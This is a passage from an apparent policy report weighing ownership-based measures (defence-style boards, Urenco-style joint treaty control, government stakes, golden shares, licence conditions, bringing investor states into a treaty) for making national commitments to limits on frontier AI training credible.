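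BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of Britain's largest defence company, operates under a special security agreement. It makes Bradley fighting vehicles for the US Army, whose manufacturer it bought for about $4 billion in 2005. Mike Turner, then chief executive of the British parent, said in 2006 that he and his British colleagues could see the subsidiary's financial results but had no access to many of its technologies and programmes. Although it owns the whole subsidiary, the parent has therefore accepted roughly the position of a passive investor.

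If a Gulf fund bought a large stake in OpenAI with a board seat, the same rules could keep the fund away from model weights and training decisions. They would require independent directors, a security committee, and controls on visits and electronic communication with the fund. For today's minority shareholders, a board resolution would probably be enough. The stronger version could be more useful to Britain. If British directors had the final say over DeepMind's compliance with a training limit, Britain could make a credible promise about DeepMind without forcing Google to sell it.

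These arrangements don't limit what a company builds. BAE's American directors prevent the British government from interfering in the Bradley programme, but they don't decide how many vehicles the Army should have. The arrangements also conflict with verification, because American security rules aim to keep foreign governments out of a contractor's facilities, while a treaty may need to let foreign inspectors in. A version for AI developers would have to give inspectors access that it denied to foreign shareholders.

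### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Enriching uranium means increasing its share of the isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need a few per cent and weapons need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Like a frontier AI developer, Urenco sells a commercial product using technology that could also be extremely dangerous.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together in the Treaty of Almelo of 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, the joint enterprise, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest. The German government owns no shares, but the treaty binds it in the same way as the other two. The treaty forbids Urenco from producing weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and requires the three governments to ensure that the company's technology doesn't help a country without nuclear weapons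 acquire them.

A joint committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. The committee decides questions such as safeguards, secrecy and transfers of technology abroad, and each government has a veto. Urenco's managers run the business, but they can't share centrifuge designs with a new country just because the shareholders would profit.

This arrangement can strengthen a commitment. Each government has accepted the same limits, so no owner's government is free to demand more. If one government wanted to relax a safeguard, it would need the others to agree. Dutch politicians used this leverage in the late 1970s, when their demands for stricter safeguards delayed Urenco's plans to supply Brazil. A purely German company might have faced less resistance at home.

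Joint ownership of Urenco did not prevent the worst leak of its technology. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project. He visited the plant at Almelo, translated secret documents and returned to Pakistan in 1975 with knowledge of the designs and suppliers. Pakistan used them to build a bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had access to the technology without owning a share in Urenco, and the Dutch authorities didn't stop him.

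The veto can also keep an owner from selling. Britain announced in 2013 that it planned to sell its third of Urenco, and the German utilities wanted to sell too. But any sale required the governments to agree on how to protect the technology, and the sale never happened. An investor such as MGX would dislike a rule that made its Anthropic shares so hard to sell.

The arrangement has nevertheless adapted to new countries. Urenco built a large enrichment plant in New Mexico under a 1992 agreement between its three governments and the United States. The United States allowed a company partly owned by two European governments to enrich uranium on American soil, a more sensitive activity than running the reactor it refused to let EDF build. The reactor ban did not apply because enrichment plants come under different licensing provisions.

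Copying Urenco's full arrangement would suit very few AI developers. It would require the United States to give Abu Dhabi or Singapore a veto over some of Anthropic's decisions, although neither government owns close to a third of the company. Public shareholders would also come from too many countries for every government to have a seat. The arrangement might suit a new joint laboratory or a large data centre such as Stargate UAE, where two governments could agree in advance on which models the site may train and who may inspect it. For existing developers, the shared duty is the part worth copying, and it can be adopted without shared control.

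### Should the US government own part of each developer?

In June 2026 the news outlet NOTUS reported that American officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies. President Trump confirmed the discussions the next day and said "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households. OpenAI had proposed a similar Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper that spring. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 per cent of the companies, and Trump said his and Sanders's economic views were not so far apart.

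Trump was still exploring the idea on 22 June (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*). Sam Altman also suggested that the other leading developers each contribute 5 per cent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). By early December, no public report showed that any developer had handed over shares.

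A 5 per cent stake would give the government very little control. If Anthropic issued it as new Class A shares, the government would have less than 4 per cent of the general vote. Even Sanders's 50 per cent stake would carry only about 30 per cent of the vote, because the founders' share would still carry 50.1 per cent. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, a deal that The Cairo Review treats as a precedent for AI. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

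A 5 per cent public stake in OpenAI and Anthropic could easily weaken the government's will to restrain developers. At valuations of $1.4 trillion and $1.8 trillion, the stake would be worth about $160 billion, or some $1,200 for each American household. If a training limit cut both companies' value by 40 per cent, the public would lose $64 billion, or nearly $500 per household. The federal budget could absorb that loss, but millions of voters would have a new reason to oppose the limit.

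*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the same conflict between owning a company and regulating it. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggested that developers may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. If so, a rival government would have good reason to see the stake as a bad sign. The stake would also barely reduce foreign owners' holdings, since issuing 5 per cent of new shares would reduce MGX's 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

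There are better reasons for a public stake, such as sharing the profits of AI more widely. A government with that aim could reduce the conflict by putting its stake in an independent fund that also owned many other companies. A tax on developers' profits would raise a similar conflict, though a much less visible one.

### Golden shares

A golden share, like the government's at U.S. Steel, gives its holder a veto without a large financial interest. A golden share in a frontier developer could require the company to get government consent before training above a treaty limit, sending weights abroad or moving its legal seat. Foreign shareholders couldn't remove the veto by buying more shares.

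Britain uses a special share in BAE Systems to limit foreign ownership directly. The share protects company rules that bar any single foreign shareholder from holding more than 15 per cent of the votes and require the chief executive to be British. BAE still has many foreign shareholders and raises money on the stock market like other large companies. A similar cap at an American developer would cause little disruption, because even SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is below 15 per cent.

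The first known use of the U.S. Steel share is less encouraging. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use the golden share's veto to keep production going, and the company reversed its decision. A president who wanted to win an AI race could use a badly drafted golden share in the same way, to stop a cautious developer from pausing.

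A golden share also leaves the decision to whoever holds it. If the president could approve a training run above the treaty's limit, another government would know that the United States was able to comply, but not whether it would. A statute could solve this by forbidding the holder to consent to anything the treaty banned. But that statute would already bind the developer, so the golden share would mainly be a faster way to enforce it.

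EU governments have less freedom to use golden shares. The EU's highest court has struck down several for discouraging investment from other member states, but it has accepted narrow ones that protected essential energy supplies. France could probably defend a veto over moving Mistral's most dangerous model weights abroad more easily than a general right to approve the company's shareholders.

### Licences with conditions on owners

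A licensing system could combine the useful parts of these models. To train a model above an agreed size, a developer would have to disclose its large shareholders and lenders, deny foreign investors access to model weights, and certify that no agreement let an investor block or punish compliance with the treaty. The last condition would address terms like SoftBank's, which once let it reduce its funding if OpenAI didn't reorganise. The regulator could suspend the licence if the developer broke these conditions.

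Conditions that apply to every large developer would fill gaps that CFIUS leaves, because they wouldn't depend on a particular foreign purchase. They would also cover domestic investors. If Amazon could punish Anthropic for obeying a training limit, a treaty partner should worry as much as if a Qatari investor held the same right.

Listed airlines can monitor and restrict their shareholders. IAG keeps separate registers of British, Spanish, other EU and non-EU holders, and its board can suspend voting rights or force sales. Lufthansa may buy back shares when foreigners hold 40 per cent of its capital, and can require the most recent buyers to sell when foreign ownership reaches 50 per cent. Yet Buissing doubts that such registers are accurate, because intermediaries hold most listed shares and the owners can change every day.

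An AI regulator should therefore avoid conditions that depend on the nationality of every small shareholder. Conditions on the rights attached to large stakes would be easier to check, because those rights appear in contracts the developer has signed. They would also do less harm in smaller countries. Mistral has raised money from several American venture capital firms, and a strict French limit on foreign ownership might leave it unable to compete.

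### Bringing investor states into the agreement

Few governments would need to join, because Japan, Singapore, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates account for most of the large known foreign stakes in American developers. They could accept the same training limit at home, promise that their state funds won't finance work above it elsewhere, and give up arbitration claims over the limit. The funds could keep their shares and votes.

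Unlike an ownership cap, applying the treaty's limits to the investor state would address the most serious risk, that the state builds or finances the forbidden work itself. If Abu Dhabi accepted a limit on its own data centres, for example, it would also want the United States to enforce that limit, because otherwise American developers would get ahead. MGX might still lobby for a looser limit, but Abu Dhabi would have a reason to oppose secret exceptions for OpenAI.

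Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates showed some willingness to cooperate by signing the San Francisco Declaration, but a training limit would require much more of them. The Emirates would probably want something in return, such as secure access to American chips. The United States has less left to offer because it has already given the Emirates easier access without asking for such a limit. It could still make continued access depend on accepting one.

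The parties should be careful about copying Urenco's veto. Three neighbouring governments can reach unanimous decisions about one company, but if ten governments each had a veto over updates to an AI limit, the limit might quickly become obsolete as training methods improved. The parties could let a large majority adjust technical thresholds and require unanimity only for changes to the basic duties.

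Private investors could still finance a forbidden training run. SoftBank, for example, is not part of the Japanese state, so Japan would need a domestic law to stop it from doing so. A fund could also collect money from countries that hadn't joined the treaty. Rules on trade with non-parties would still matter, but they would cover fewer rich countries.

The table compares the measures with the four ways foreign ownership could weaken a promise, on the assumption that a treaty limit already exists.

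| Measure | Legal power | Cost of acting | Political will | Escape abroad | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on foreign votes, as for airlines | Little effect | No | No | Only if the developer must also keep its work at home | Less investment, and constant checks on shareholders |
| Ban on foreign-controlled licensees, as for reactors | The licence helps; the ban adds little | Partly, by keeping out large foreign claimants | Partly | No, and it may drive foreign-owned laboratories away | Lost projects and less competition |
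| Defence-style boards | Partly, by stopping owners from obstructing compliance | No | No | Partly, by keeping technology from owners | Expensive oversight and conflict with foreign inspections |
| Joint treaty control, as at Urenco | Yes | Yes, if the treaty rules out claims | Yes, because other governments can object | Partly; Khan still took the designs | Foreign vetoes, slow decisions and shares that are hard to sell |
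| US government stake | No | No | May make it worse | No | The regulator profits when developers grow |
| Golden share | Yes, but only for that company | No | No; it depends on the holder | Partly, by blocking a move or transfer | Presidents can use it for other purposes |
| Licence with conditions on investors' rights | Yes | No | Partly, if the regulator is independent | Partly, if it covers foreign subsidiaries | A new regulator, paperwork and lawsuits |
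| Investor states join the treaty | No effect on the home state's power | Yes, if they waive claims | Partly, by giving them an interest in compliance | Yes, within their territory and for their state funds | Concessions to persuade them, and slower amendments |
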